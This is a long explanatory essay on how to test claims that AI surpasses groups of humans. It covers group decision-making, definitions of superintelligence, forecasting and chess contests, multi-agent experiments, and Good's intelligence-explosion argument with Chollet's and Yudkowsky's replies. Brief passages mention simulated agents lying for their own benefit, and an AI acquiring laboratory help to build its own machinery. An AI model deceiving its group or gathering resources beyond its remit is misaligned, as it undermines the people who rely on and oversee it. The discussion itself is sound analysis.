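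Without such a proof, a group can fail even when its members together have all the information they need. Suppose three managers are choosing between two candidates. Adams has six strengths, but each manager knows about a different two. Baker has three strengths, and every manager knows about all of them. Each manager therefore prefers Baker at first, and if they voted, they would unanimously choose the wrong candidate. Condorcet's theorem wouldn't help, because their errors have the same cause. They would choose Adams if they pooled what they knew, but people in meetings tend to talk about what everyone already knows. A 2012 review of 65 such experiments found that groups were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer when the information was split up like this than when every member had all of it.

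When four people brainstorm by taking turns to speak, each spends most of the session waiting, and some ideas are lost. In a 1958 experiment, groups of four produced only about half as many different ideas as the combined lists of four people working alone contained. AI could therefore surpass the output of a company's meetings more easily than the combined output of the same employees working separately.

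A claim that AI will surpass "a team of experts" needs to specify how the team works, because an AI that beats a badly run committee may still lose to the committee's best member.

### Whether human intelligence is mainly collective

Some writers think the individual is the wrong comparison. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, first published in The Conversation, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue that human intelligence is "social, embodied and collective", and that even the most advanced ideas depend on a shared language, methods and institutions that no individual created. They say AI systems handle information in isolation and don't cooperate or negotiate meaning. They call it a "category error" to compare the two as if they competed on the same terms. Chollet has used a related view of intelligence to argue against an "intelligence explosion".

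Bakshi defends a more careful version. A model trained on court judgments has the products of the legal tradition, but it hasn't heard a dispute or written an opinion that later courts had to follow. Bakshi considers it well supported that the intelligence behind human civilisation is spread across processes like these, but says it is harder to show that any general intelligence must take part in them. Bakshi leaves open whether, on this argument, a single-system AGI would be insufficient or merely incomplete.

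The evidence for the first part of the thesis is strong. Nobody invents the 14-step arrow alone, and the contrast between North and South Korea suggests how much institutions can matter when individuals are alike. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's claim that groups can outperform their most capable members is also true under the conditions they give, which include good communication and coordination, but the hiring example shows that those conditions are often missing.

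But a collective product can still depend on individual ability. In Henrich's equation, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend partly on how well people learn. If better learners brought $\alpha/\beta$ down from 9 to 7, about 616 of them could sustain a craft that would otherwise need 4,550 people. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* reports experiments that separated the effect of working in a group from that of individual reasoning. Groups made more complex tools than individuals who worked for the same amount of time, but players' ability to reason, rather than make random changes, was also important for innovation. When two factors multiply each other like this, asking which one mainly produced the result makes as little sense as asking whether a field's area is due mainly to its length or its width.

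The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, required both other mathematicians' work and Andrew Wiles's own. Wiles worked on the theorem for about seven years, mostly alone. He relied on decades of other people's work, and he needed the help of a former student, Richard Taylor, to repair a gap in the proof. Thousands of other mathematicians had access to the same journals but did not find a proof.

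It is therefore reasonable to compare an AI with an individual. When a hospital compares an AI with a radiologist, both draw on the same inherited knowledge, because the radiologist has also learned from textbooks and teachers. The comparison can show which of them reads scans better. It becomes misleading only if somebody uses the result as evidence of how the AI compares with hospitals or medical science.

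Whether AI works in isolation depends partly on how people set it up. Li and colleagues describe systems in which AI agents take different roles and work towards a shared goal. Bakshi's distinction between having the products of a culture and taking part in it is more durable than the claim that AI works in isolation, and researchers can check whether an AI takes part by following what happens to its work. If other people rely on a result, find its mistakes and build on the corrected version, the AI has contributed to cumulative culture in the same way as a person they know only through a paper.

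## Comparing an AI system with a group of people

Testers can hire an expert to compare with an AI system, or collect new problems to test its general problem-solving, but they can't test all of humanity. To check a claim such as Musk's forecast of AI "smarter than all of humanity collectively", they have to replace humanity with a group that someone could at least imagine assembling, and then decide what the group and the AI system may each use.

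### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways in which a system could be far ahead of people. A *speed superintelligence* does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, "Speed superintelligence"). A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, "Quality superintelligence"), roughly as people are compared with other animals.

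A tester can compare speed by timing the AI system and the group on the same work. Testing collective ability requires work that many people or programs can share. Quality is the hardest to establish because it means solving problems that people couldn't solve in practice, and people may still be able to solve a problem that they haven't solved yet. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted proof that solutions to one version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in a finite time. Mathematicians hadn't proved this themselves, but nobody knows whether they would have done so with another ten years.

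Speed and numbers can partly replace each other. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests that a fast enough system could do whatever a comparable group can, by doing the parts one after another and saving the cost of communication. The reverse doesn't hold, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones. If a share $q$ of a job has to be done in sequence and $n$ equally good workers split the rest, the time they need, as a fraction of one worker's time, is

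$$q + \frac{1-q}{n}$$

With $q = 0.1$, even 10,000 workers finish slightly less than ten times as fast as one worker, so a single worker who did everything ten times as fast would finish before the whole group. The guide notes, as a counterexample, that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but adds that a fast system could also try different approaches at different times.

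Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so they have the same "indirect reach". But a forecast with a date has to be judged on what the system can do by that date, and a system that is only fast may not have built the other forms by then.

### A research field with ten years to work

Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, come closest to specifying a group that an AI would have to beat. They define ASI as a system that reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, each group working for ten years on a single problem with the technology and "cultural artifacts" (such as textbooks) available in 2010. The AI would also need less time, perhaps a tenth as much or less. They explain only some of these conditions, but the purpose of each is fairly clear.

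| Clause | What it does |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of people | Makes the group about as big as a specialised research field or a large corporation |
| Experts, well coordinated | Rules out an easy win over a badly run committee |
| Ten years | Gives people time for a long project |
| A single problem | Puts the whole group's effort into the task being compared |
| The technology of 2010 | Stops the human side from improving as AI improves |
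| Reliably, on virtually all tasks | Rules out lucky wins and narrow systems such as AlphaFold |
| A tenth of the time | Makes ASI a clear step beyond matching the group |

The fixed date matters most because people become more capable as their tools and education improve, which raises the standard for being "better than humans". In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI of their own and giving it the task. A definition that allowed this would be impossible to meet. Genewein and colleagues judge that a group starting from 2010 couldn't build an ASI within its ten years. In the ten years after 2010, all the world's AI researchers and chip makers together got as far as GPT-3, which supports this judgment.

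The cutoff date for the group's technology and its time limit have to be chosen together. A group with 2010 technology and no deadline would presumably develop ASI eventually, while a group with 2026 technology and ten years would have a considerable head start.

If the definition compares AI with people from a fixed date, an AI that outperforms the experts of 2010 might still do worse than a company whose staff use the AI tools of 2026. The headline "AI surpasses large groups of humans" would then be true by the definition but would mislead anyone deciding whether the company still needs its staff.

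Genewein and colleagues chose a high bar partly to avoid arguing about whether an AI that runs as millions of copies is an individual or a collective. But a field of 20,000 people is a small part of humanity. The world has roughly nine million researchers, enough for 450 such fields, and they work on thousands of problems at once. An AI could beat a dedicated field on any problem it was given and still achieve less in a year than humanity does. Whether that AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" depends on whether Musk meant the best result on one problem or total output.

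It is also unclear how much more 20,000 experts would achieve than 2,000. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one participant reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised, saying it can't absorb most of what scientists produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. Genewein and colleagues assume that their imaginary group is well coordinated, so it would be far more productive than any real field if bad organisation caused the decline, but not if the easy discoveries ran out.

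A "collective" here means the best that a large group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. Under this definition, an AI can't surpass a collective just because a particular group was badly organized. But nobody can observe this hypothetical best, so testers have to use real groups, which will usually do worse.

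The speed clause is the easiest to misjudge. Some work involves waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait. If more than a tenth of the group's ten years is unavoidable waiting, no AI can finish in one year. If a twentieth is waiting, the AI has to do everything else 19 times as fast. An AI might replace some experiments with simulations, but if a drug has to be followed in patients for five years, meeting the clause depends more on biology than on intelligence. "Virtually all tasks" may leave room for such exceptions, though Genewein and colleagues don't specify how many.

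### When people no longer add anything

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition. A system is an ASI if it performs virtually identically alone and together with a large group of people. In symbols, where $S$ is the system, $G$ the group and $Y$ their performance,

$$Y(S + G) \approx Y(S)$$

Requiring that an AI system gain nothing from a group's help is a stricter standard than requiring that it beat the group. If the people are free to ignore the AI and do the work themselves, a well-coordinated combination can't do worse than either side alone, so a system that gains nothing from the group must be at least as good as the group. But a system can beat the group and still benefit from its help. For example, if the AI scores 90, the group scores 70 and the two together score 97, the AI has beaten the group, but the people still improve the result.

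Genewein and colleagues set the definition aside for two reasons. It may set a much higher bar than they want, because people could keep improving themselves with AI and go on contributing long after AI had overtaken them. They also think it encourages the mistaken belief that people would be obsolete once they could add no thinking to an ASI's work, when somebody would still have to use the ASI to produce things that people find useful.

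The second reason is an objection to the test's name more than to the test itself, which has the practical advantage of not requiring 20,000 experts from 2010. The same AI does a set of tasks twice, once alone and once with a human team that can overrule it, and the tester compares the results. A hospital could do this next month with its own radiologists. It would learn what it needs to know, although the result would apply only to those radiologists and those scans.

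### Copies, budgets and tools

Anyone who wants a real test still has to settle several things that the definitions leave open.

A claim that AI surpasses a group of people should specify how many copies of the AI take part. Programs can be copied along with everything they have learned, so a company with one expert-level model can run a thousand copies if it has enough computers. It would be odd to forbid this in a comparison with a group. But the copies aren't independent of one another. If they share a mistaken belief, a vote among them will confirm it, as would a vote among people who all read the same newspaper. The claim should therefore state the number of copies or, better, a budget that limits it.

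If an AI system and a group of people have equal time, the AI can use as many computers as its owner can afford. If they have equal money, the result depends heavily on prices, so a claim about equal money needs to specify the date of those prices. Paying 20,000 experts $150,000 a year for ten years costs $30 billion. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold annual fall, an AI workload that costs $30 billion today would cost about $29 million in five years, even with no improvement in the AI's abilities.

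Equal energy budgets are useful for comparing computers with each other, but hardly for comparing computers with people, because the result depends on how much of people's energy use the tester counts. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 20,000 bodies use as much energy in ten years as a 100-megawatt data centre uses in 73 days. If the tester instead counts everything an average American uses, including heating, transport and goods, the figure is nearer 10,000 watts per person, and the same group's ten-year total would run the data centre for 20 years.

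Denying an AI system access to existing techniques and textbooks would make the comparison less fair, because people inherit them too. But the comparison is also skewed if only one side has already seen the answer. For example, if the people have only the knowledge available in 2010 and the task is to find a cheap way of editing genes, a current model can recall CRISPR, the method that biologists developed in 2012. To avoid this, the tester can use a model trained only on text from before 2010, or choose problems that nobody has solved yet.

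Whether the people may use AI depends on the purpose of the comparison. Comparing the system with people who have no AI measures it against unaided human ability. Comparing it with people who use last year's AI shows what the new system adds, and comparing it with people who use the new system tests whether people still add anything to it. All three comparisons are reasonable, and a system might outperform people in one but not another.

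Chloe could put the choices together like this:

> System S and teams of 50 experts each have $10 million and one year. S runs as many copies as the money buys, and the teams have the AI tools on sale in January 2026. S produces better solutions than the teams on at least 15 of 20 problems drawn at random from a public list of unsolved ones.

Specialists would judge the solutions without knowing which side had produced them. If the two sides were equally good, the AI would win 15 or more of the 20 problems only about 2% of the time. The human teams alone would cost $200 million, which helps explain why nobody has run such a test. A cheaper version would use teams of 5, 20 and 50 people on smaller problems and measure whether the AI's lead shrinks as the teams grow. If it shrinks quickly, a win over 50 people is poor evidence that the AI would beat 20,000.

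### Champions against crowds

The best-known contests between one player and a very large group are chess games. In 1999 Kasparov played more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each of their moves. He won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen played a similar game against more than 143,000 people, with 24 hours for each move, according to Rediff (2025). It ended in a draw after 32 moves.

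The crowds that played chess against Anatoly Karpov in 1996 and Garry Kasparov in 1999 had far fewer independent ideas than members. In 1999, four young players published recommendations for the crowd. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, combined suggestions and refutations from the online forum into a single tree of analysis, and the crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Strong grandmasters began sending her their ideas. The 1996 crowd had no help of this kind and lost easily.

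The crowd that played Magnus Carlsen in 2025 had five coaches. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that it cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 a move, so roughly one registered player in nine voted on a typical move. On the fifth move, 35% voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and the blunder came within 700 votes of winning the vote.

The games show that a brilliant individual can hold off a crowd of this kind, and that the crowd's organisation affects its strength more than its size does. They don't show that groups play worse than individuals, because neither crowd was the best team humanity could have put together. In 1999, the crowd also used chess programs, and Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players.

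Computers now beat the world's best chess players, and there is no reason to think a larger group of people would beat the computers. The claim that computers are better than humanity at chess is therefore about as settled as such a claim can be, as long as the people may not use computers. If they may, they can play whatever move Stockfish suggests and will usually draw. The human baseline changes with the tools people have, which is why Genewein and colleagues had to fix a date for it.

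### Forecasting teams

AI systems and people have competed as groups in forecasting. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI programs, or bots, give probabilities for future events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Ten of its best human forecasters, the "Pros", answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their answers. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' probabilities. Metaculus chooses the ten bots for the AI team by their results on questions the Pros didn't answer, so it doesn't pick them for doing well on the questions used to compare the teams.

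Metaculus's scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, if the bots gave probability $p_B$ to what happened and the Pros gave it $p_H$, the bots' score against the Pros is

$$100 \ln\left(\frac{p_B}{p_H}\right)$$

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 73%, and it happens, the bots score about −20. If the Pros had given it 62%, the bots would score about −3. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average scores so far.

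| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pro team |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is so small that chance would produce one at least as large about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. This doesn't prove that they are equal, because the 95% confidence interval in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been slightly better or noticeably worse. But the Pros no longer have the large lead they had in 2025.

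Comparing individuals would have given a different impression. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, but by summer only four did. The best bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while the team of ten bots came within 1.25 points of the Pro team, so pooling the bots' forecasts apparently closed much of the gap. These spring results support a reader who, commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *how well can large language models predict the future*, objected to comparing one model with the median of a crowd of people, since a crowd's median usually beats its members.

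ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. A system from Cassi AI ranked above that median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

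Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but two of its objections are strong. First, the human forecasts date from July 2024. The institute uses them to estimate how people would have done on later questions, and it admits that these estimates become less reliable over time. Second, the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Discussion and updating are normally part of the method, and experiments have found that teams do better than individuals.

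Good Judgment also points out that when an earlier model, GPT-4.5, was shown market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A group of people produces a market price, so a bot that copies it can't be much less accurate than the group, but can't show that it is more accurate either. It is unknown whether today's best systems copy market prices. This objection applies less to Metaculus's results, because its human forecasts are current and hidden from the bots. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's Pros as still winning "by a large margin", but the 2026 seasons have since made that claim out of date. However, Metaculus's team forecasts are only medians, and a group of Pros who debated each question for a week might do better.

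The results of the individual contests call for more caution. In the spring Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup by late August. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that over 50 questions, a perfect forecaster would lose 24% of the time to one whose forecasts were fairly noisy.

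Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, "particularly teams of humans", at forecasting geopolitical events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their reasoning that much of the future is random and good human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. The tie in 2026 fits their prediction, but it would also fit if AI were still improving and about to overtake people. Scores from the next year or two should help show which explanation is right.

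If the outcomes of forecasting questions depend mostly on chance, forecasting is a poor test of superintelligence. Nobody can expect to predict fair coin tosses with better than 50% accuracy, so a test made up mostly of coin tosses would give a superintelligence and a sensible adult about the same score.

### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians sometimes formalise a proof, which means rewriting it in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. This takes much longer than writing the proof for human readers, who can fill in small gaps. Genewein and colleagues mention a single AI run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean, one of these languages.

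Georges Gonthier and about 15 colleagues took six years to formalise the odd order theorem, a result in algebra whose original proof takes about 250 pages. They finished in 2012. Their work isn't directly comparable with the AI's, because they had to formalise much of the basic algebra themselves, while later projects can use what others have formalised since. The AI's manuscripts may also have been far easier to formalise. For a fair comparison, a tester could give a team of AI agents and a team of mathematicians the same published proof, the same library of formalised mathematics and the same deadline.

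A win for the agents would show that they were better at formalising proofs, not at discovering them, because both sides would start with the human proof. Finding and repairing errors takes some mathematical invention, but far less than discovering the proof.

If a mathematician directed the agents, the winner would be the agents and the mathematician together. Running the same agents again without the mathematician would be an inexpensive way to find out how much the direction helped, and it is effectively the obsolescence test.

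### Inventing a training method

A test of discovery needs a problem whose answer the AI hasn't seen. Suppose researchers have just developed a better method for training AI models, and a tester asks a model that hasn't seen their work to invent an equally good method. If the human method raises a score by 20 points and the model's method raises it by 5, the model has achieved a quarter of the human gain.

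This would be a good design for Chloe's purpose, because the answer exists and the model can't look it up. But the tester would soon need a new method, because once a method is published, later models learn about it in training. If those models scored higher on the old one, that wouldn't show they had become better at inventing.

The comparison is harder on the AI than it looks, because AI researchers try many ideas and a test like this takes as its target a method that worked. The model would in effect be competing with the best of many attempts by many teams. An average research team with the same budget might also achieve very little. Still, an AI has to beat the best of those attempts to support a claim that it surpasses a whole research field.

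### Groups of AI agents

A large group of AI agents might match a research field even if one agent can't. The evidence so far suggests that this depends on how the agents work together. Li and colleagues tested MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents, by posting 2,158 very hard exam questions on it. The discussions as a whole reached the right answer on 0.14% of the questions. Working alone, GPT-5.2 got 7.0% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%.

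The agents failed more from not replying than from lack of ability. Over 98% of the posts got no comments. On the 35 that did, the discussions got 8.6% right, compared with 14.3% and 20.0% for the two single models. In another test, the researchers posted school arithmetic problems and scattered the necessary facts over several comments. Agents ignored 93 of the 103 problems, but of the 12 comments that attempted an answer, 11 were correct. Even in a game of continuing a sequence of numbers, 35 of 50 posts got no replies.

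The MoltBook result is strong evidence that large numbers alone don't produce collective intelligence. It is weak evidence about what organised agents can do, because the agents on MoltBook had no duty or incentive to answer. Posting exam questions on a human social network would also be a poor measure of what humanity can do.

Metaculus found that adding agents to a group can worsen its results, even when every agent takes part. In summer 2026, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but adding weaker bots beyond that made the forecasts worse, because a median gives poor forecasters the same weight as good ones.

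*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) examines when it is better to improve the rules of a group of agents than to use a stronger model. In one experiment, the agents had to find the right one of 12 answers using 16 cards, each of which ruled some answers out. No agent saw enough cards to solve the puzzle alone. The rules determined which agents saw which cards, and required each report to be checked against the card itself and added to a shared table if it was valid.

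| How the cards were divided | Share of decisive clues in the table | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents with two cards each | 36% | 26% |
| Three agents with four cards each, some repeated | 76% | 96% |
| Four agents with four different cards each | 100% | 100% |

A small model (8 billion parameters) with the best rules beat a much larger one (70 billion) by 58 percentage points when the larger model had the same number of calls but no such rules. In another experiment, several reports repeated the same wrong clue. Voting and debate preserved the mistake, while checking each report against the original record put the small model 68 points ahead. Extra intelligence helped little in either case, because a better reasoner still can't use a clue it never receives and may believe a false one.

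Han also reports limits to this advantage. In other tasks, where all the raw records were available, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rules because it could sort out the records without them, while DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot. So some institutions that help a weak model are unnecessary for a strong one. Rules also have to be enforceable. In a simulation where some agents lied for their own benefit, checking 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, a larger gain than from making the agents somewhat more capable. No penalty helped when the checks couldn't tell lies from honest reports. These were small artificial problems, and most of the models were well behind the current best, so the conditions under which rules help are more likely to generalize than the size of the gains.

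Formalisation meets these conditions well. A large proof can be divided into smaller ones, and a proof checker accepts or rejects every step, so dozens of agents can build on each other's work without trusting it. Research fields usually have no such checker. Researchers may wait years to learn whether an idea was right, and copies of the same model might meanwhile agree on a wrong one. Success in formalisation would therefore be a poor guide to how well the same agents would do in a field such as nutrition science.

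As with groups of people, a fair test gives a single agent the same total budget as the whole group, as Han did with the number of calls. Otherwise, a company that runs a hundred agents and gets a better answer can't tell whether the improvement came from teamwork or from using a hundred times as much computing.

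## Checking that the conclusion follows from the superiority shown

People who claim that AI surpasses humans usually go on to predict what will happen to accountants, laboratories or governments. The claim may be well posed and true but not support the prediction, because it uses one of the three readings while the prediction depends on another.

Suppose tests show that an AI plans experiments, analyses data and writes papers better than any biologist, and its owner announces that it can replace a research institute. The tests are evidence of task-level superiority, but the owner is claiming group-level capability. In the notation used earlier, the tests show that $s(A,t) > s(p,t)$ for every person $p$, and the owner concludes that $s(A,t) > s(G,t)$ for the institute $G$. If the best biologist working alone would score 70 at developing a vaccine, the AI 80 and the institute 95, the AI outperforms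 every individual biologist but not the institute.

People can make the same mistake with the other readings. An AI that learns unfamiliar games faster than people may still keep worse accounts than an accountant. Even if it keeps better accounts, it may fail to adapt when the tax system changes. Anyone who infers one kind of superiority from another needs a premise that connects them and evidence for that premise. I. J. Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion", which underlies many predictions about superhuman AI, has a gap of this kind.

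### Good's argument, line by line

Good was a statistician. In an early form of the argument, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby and then, for slightly more money, of a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the well-known version of 1965, which has five steps:

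1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

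The first line is a definition that requires the machine to beat any person at every intellectual activity. No individual meets this best-at-each-task standard, but it is still a comparison with individuals, so a machine could meet it and achieve less than a large laboratory.

The second line is true of machines that one person can design, such as mousetraps, because "those activities" are the activities of a single person. It doesn't cover advanced computer chips, which nobody designs alone. Each person does part of the job, and the company produces the design.

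This causes a problem in the third line. Let $I(U)$ be the intelligence of the machine $U$, and let $q(x)$ be the intelligence of the best machine that $x$ can design. By definition, $q(U) > q(p)$ for every person $p$. For an explosion to start, $U$ has to be able to design a more intelligent machine than itself, that is, $q(U) > I(U)$. If one person $p$ designed $U$, this follows, because $I(U) \le q(p) < q(U)$. If an organisation $G$ designed $U$, we know only that $I(U) \le q(G)$, and $q(G)$ may be far higher than $q(p)$ for any person $p$.

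For example, the best human designer working alone might design a machine rated 20, while a company might design one rated 100. The company's machine, working alone, might design one rated 60. It would then be three times as good at design as the best human, but it couldn't design a machine as good as itself.

Good could reply that a machine that surpasses people at everything can do each engineer's part in turn, including the manager's. That seems right, but doing the parts in turn takes time. If 2,000 people took three years over a design, a machine working at human speed would need about 6,000 years. To finish in three years, it would have to work 2,000 times as fast, or in many places at once. Good did expect something like this. In remarks collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he supposed that computer components might pulse a million times faster than those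 of the brain, and thought that the machine would probably also have to be "ultraparallel". The argument therefore depends on speed or numbers as well as on beating "any man", but Good mentions neither in its five lines.

The fourth line assumes that each improvement leads to another that is large enough to keep the process going. The fifth adds that people will have nothing left to contribute. Good held that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. But a machine that beats every human designer might do even better with a human company's help, so the fifth line requires the stricter obsolescence test, in which adding people makes no difference.

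### Who designs machines?

The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010 that self-improving superhuman intelligences already exist, and that Intel is one. Magnus Vinding's *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* quotes the example. Intel uses teams of people and computers to design its chips. Better chips make its computers faster, so they can run more sophisticated simulations and take over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each design. This loop had been running for decades, yet Intel's growth was slowing.

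The example shows fairly clearly that groups design machines, and that a feedback loop doesn't have to cause an explosion. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did all the work, because the computers in Intel's loop got faster every year but the engineers didn't, and Intel couldn't copy its engineers.

Katja Grace makes a similar point about weapons in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted scientist of the time. We should expect an AI somewhat more capable than a person to save a good deal of effort on such a project, but not to do it alone. Grace allows for exceptions in fields where few people work or where a handful of them account for most of the progress.

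### Chollet's objection and two replies

François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence underlies the ARC puzzles, argued against Good's conclusion in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The computer scientist Boaz Barak also responded, on the blog Windows on Theory, and agreed with more of the essay than Yudkowsky did.

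Chollet's first point is that intelligence is situational. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. Improving a brain without improving its surroundings would therefore be like speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. Yudkowsky replies that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed people who had centuries of study to draw on. This is a good answer to the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, and it can't yet do that for a hospital ward or a chip factory, so learning might take much longer there.

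Chollet also argues that if the brain mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power, and they mostly don't. Barak agrees that intelligence alone has seldom explained anyone's influence, and mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. Yudkowsky answers that human brains are all nearly the same. Einstein's wasn't 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast. He adds that it would have been a mistake to infer that humans couldn't build a rocket because the cleverest chimpanzees never did. Yudkowsky is right about machines far outside the human range, but the lives of geniuses are still relevant evidence about an AI only slightly better than the best person.

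The third point bears most on Good. Chollet argues that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than a person. He says civilisation will do it, using books, computers and billions of brains over thousands of years, and that a single AI will be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself. Yudkowsky takes this to assume that no single system can get much further than civilisation on any problem, which has been false at least since Deep Blue. Anyone who thinks designing AI is different from playing chess has to explain why. Yudkowsky also cites Kasparov's win over the crowd, but for the reasons given earlier, this is weak evidence.

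A chess player needs only a board, while a designer of AI needs chips, electricity and data, which thousands of other organisations supply. This dependence would limit an AI cut off from civilisation, but a company can give its AI the same data centres that its researchers use. Both then rely on what civilisation has built, so the question is whether the AI does the researchers' share of the work better than all of them together.

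Chollet also claims that brains were never "a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but wait as long as before for their computers, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. By the earlier formula for sequential work, this implies that researchers now spend only about 2% of their time on waiting that faster thinking can't shorten. If they spend 10%, and can't change their methods to wait less, the speedup is slightly under 10. Yudkowsky expects them to reduce the waiting by switching to smaller experiments. Even a speedup of 10 would fit a decade of progress into a year, so Chollet's claim looks too strong, but the speedup depends more on the waiting than on how clever the researchers are.

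The last dispute is over whether civilisation's self-improvement is speeding up. Chollet says that science makes roughly linear progress despite having ever more people and better tools. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames bureaucracy, and points out that the world economy has grown exponentially. Barak thinks science is accelerating because physics and computers improve each other. They may partly be disagreeing about units, since without an agreed unit of scientific progress, the same history can be described as linear or exponential. Chalmers notes that if intelligence explodes on one scale, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't. For example, the numbers 10, 100 and 1,000 grow exponentially, but their logarithms, 1, 2 and 3, grow linearly.

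Chollet's essay gives good reason to doubt that an explosion would follow just because an AI had surpassed every individual, but it doesn't show that an explosion is impossible. Barak argues that simulating a population of even average people, larger and faster than ours, would speed up scientific discovery. This argument avoids Chollet's objection because it starts from a group and so doesn't need to switch readings of "surpass humans". Barak doubts that progress will come this way, though, and expects it to come from better tools.

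### Cognitive ability and achieving goals

The meaning of "intelligence" can also change between premise and conclusion, even if the comparator stays the same. Vinding distinguishes cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, from the ability to achieve goals in general. Someone might define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, show that an AI has great cognitive ability, and conclude that it can achieve almost anything.

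Vinding asks what would change if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would not go faster, and power plants would not produce more electricity. People might improve the machines more quickly, but many engines and power plants already run at 15–40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. At 40%, efficiency can double only once, and at 15% only twice. If a million times as many agents wrote software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon limit them. In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), Vinding compares intelligence with a country's GDP, a single informative number that depends on countless things and that few people expect to explode when it reaches a certain level.

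The distinction is useful for checking arguments, because nearly all the tests in earlier sections measure cognitive ability. But it doesn't settle how much an AI could achieve, because cognitive ability is one way of getting tools. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that understands proteins well enough to design its own biological machinery. If the AI can get a laboratory to make the proteins, it may not need most of what the human economy produces. Whether it can depends on laboratories and the people who run them, which a test of reasoning doesn't measure.

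In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) draws a similar line between intelligence and what he calls intellectual powers. He argues that people owe their success more to cumulative culture than to clever brains. In 1846 two well-equipped British ships became stuck in the ice off King William Island, in the Arctic, and everyone on the expedition died. Roald Amundsen later survived two winters there because the local Inuit taught him how. An AI that surpassed our intelligence would therefore not have acquired the main thing that made us successful.

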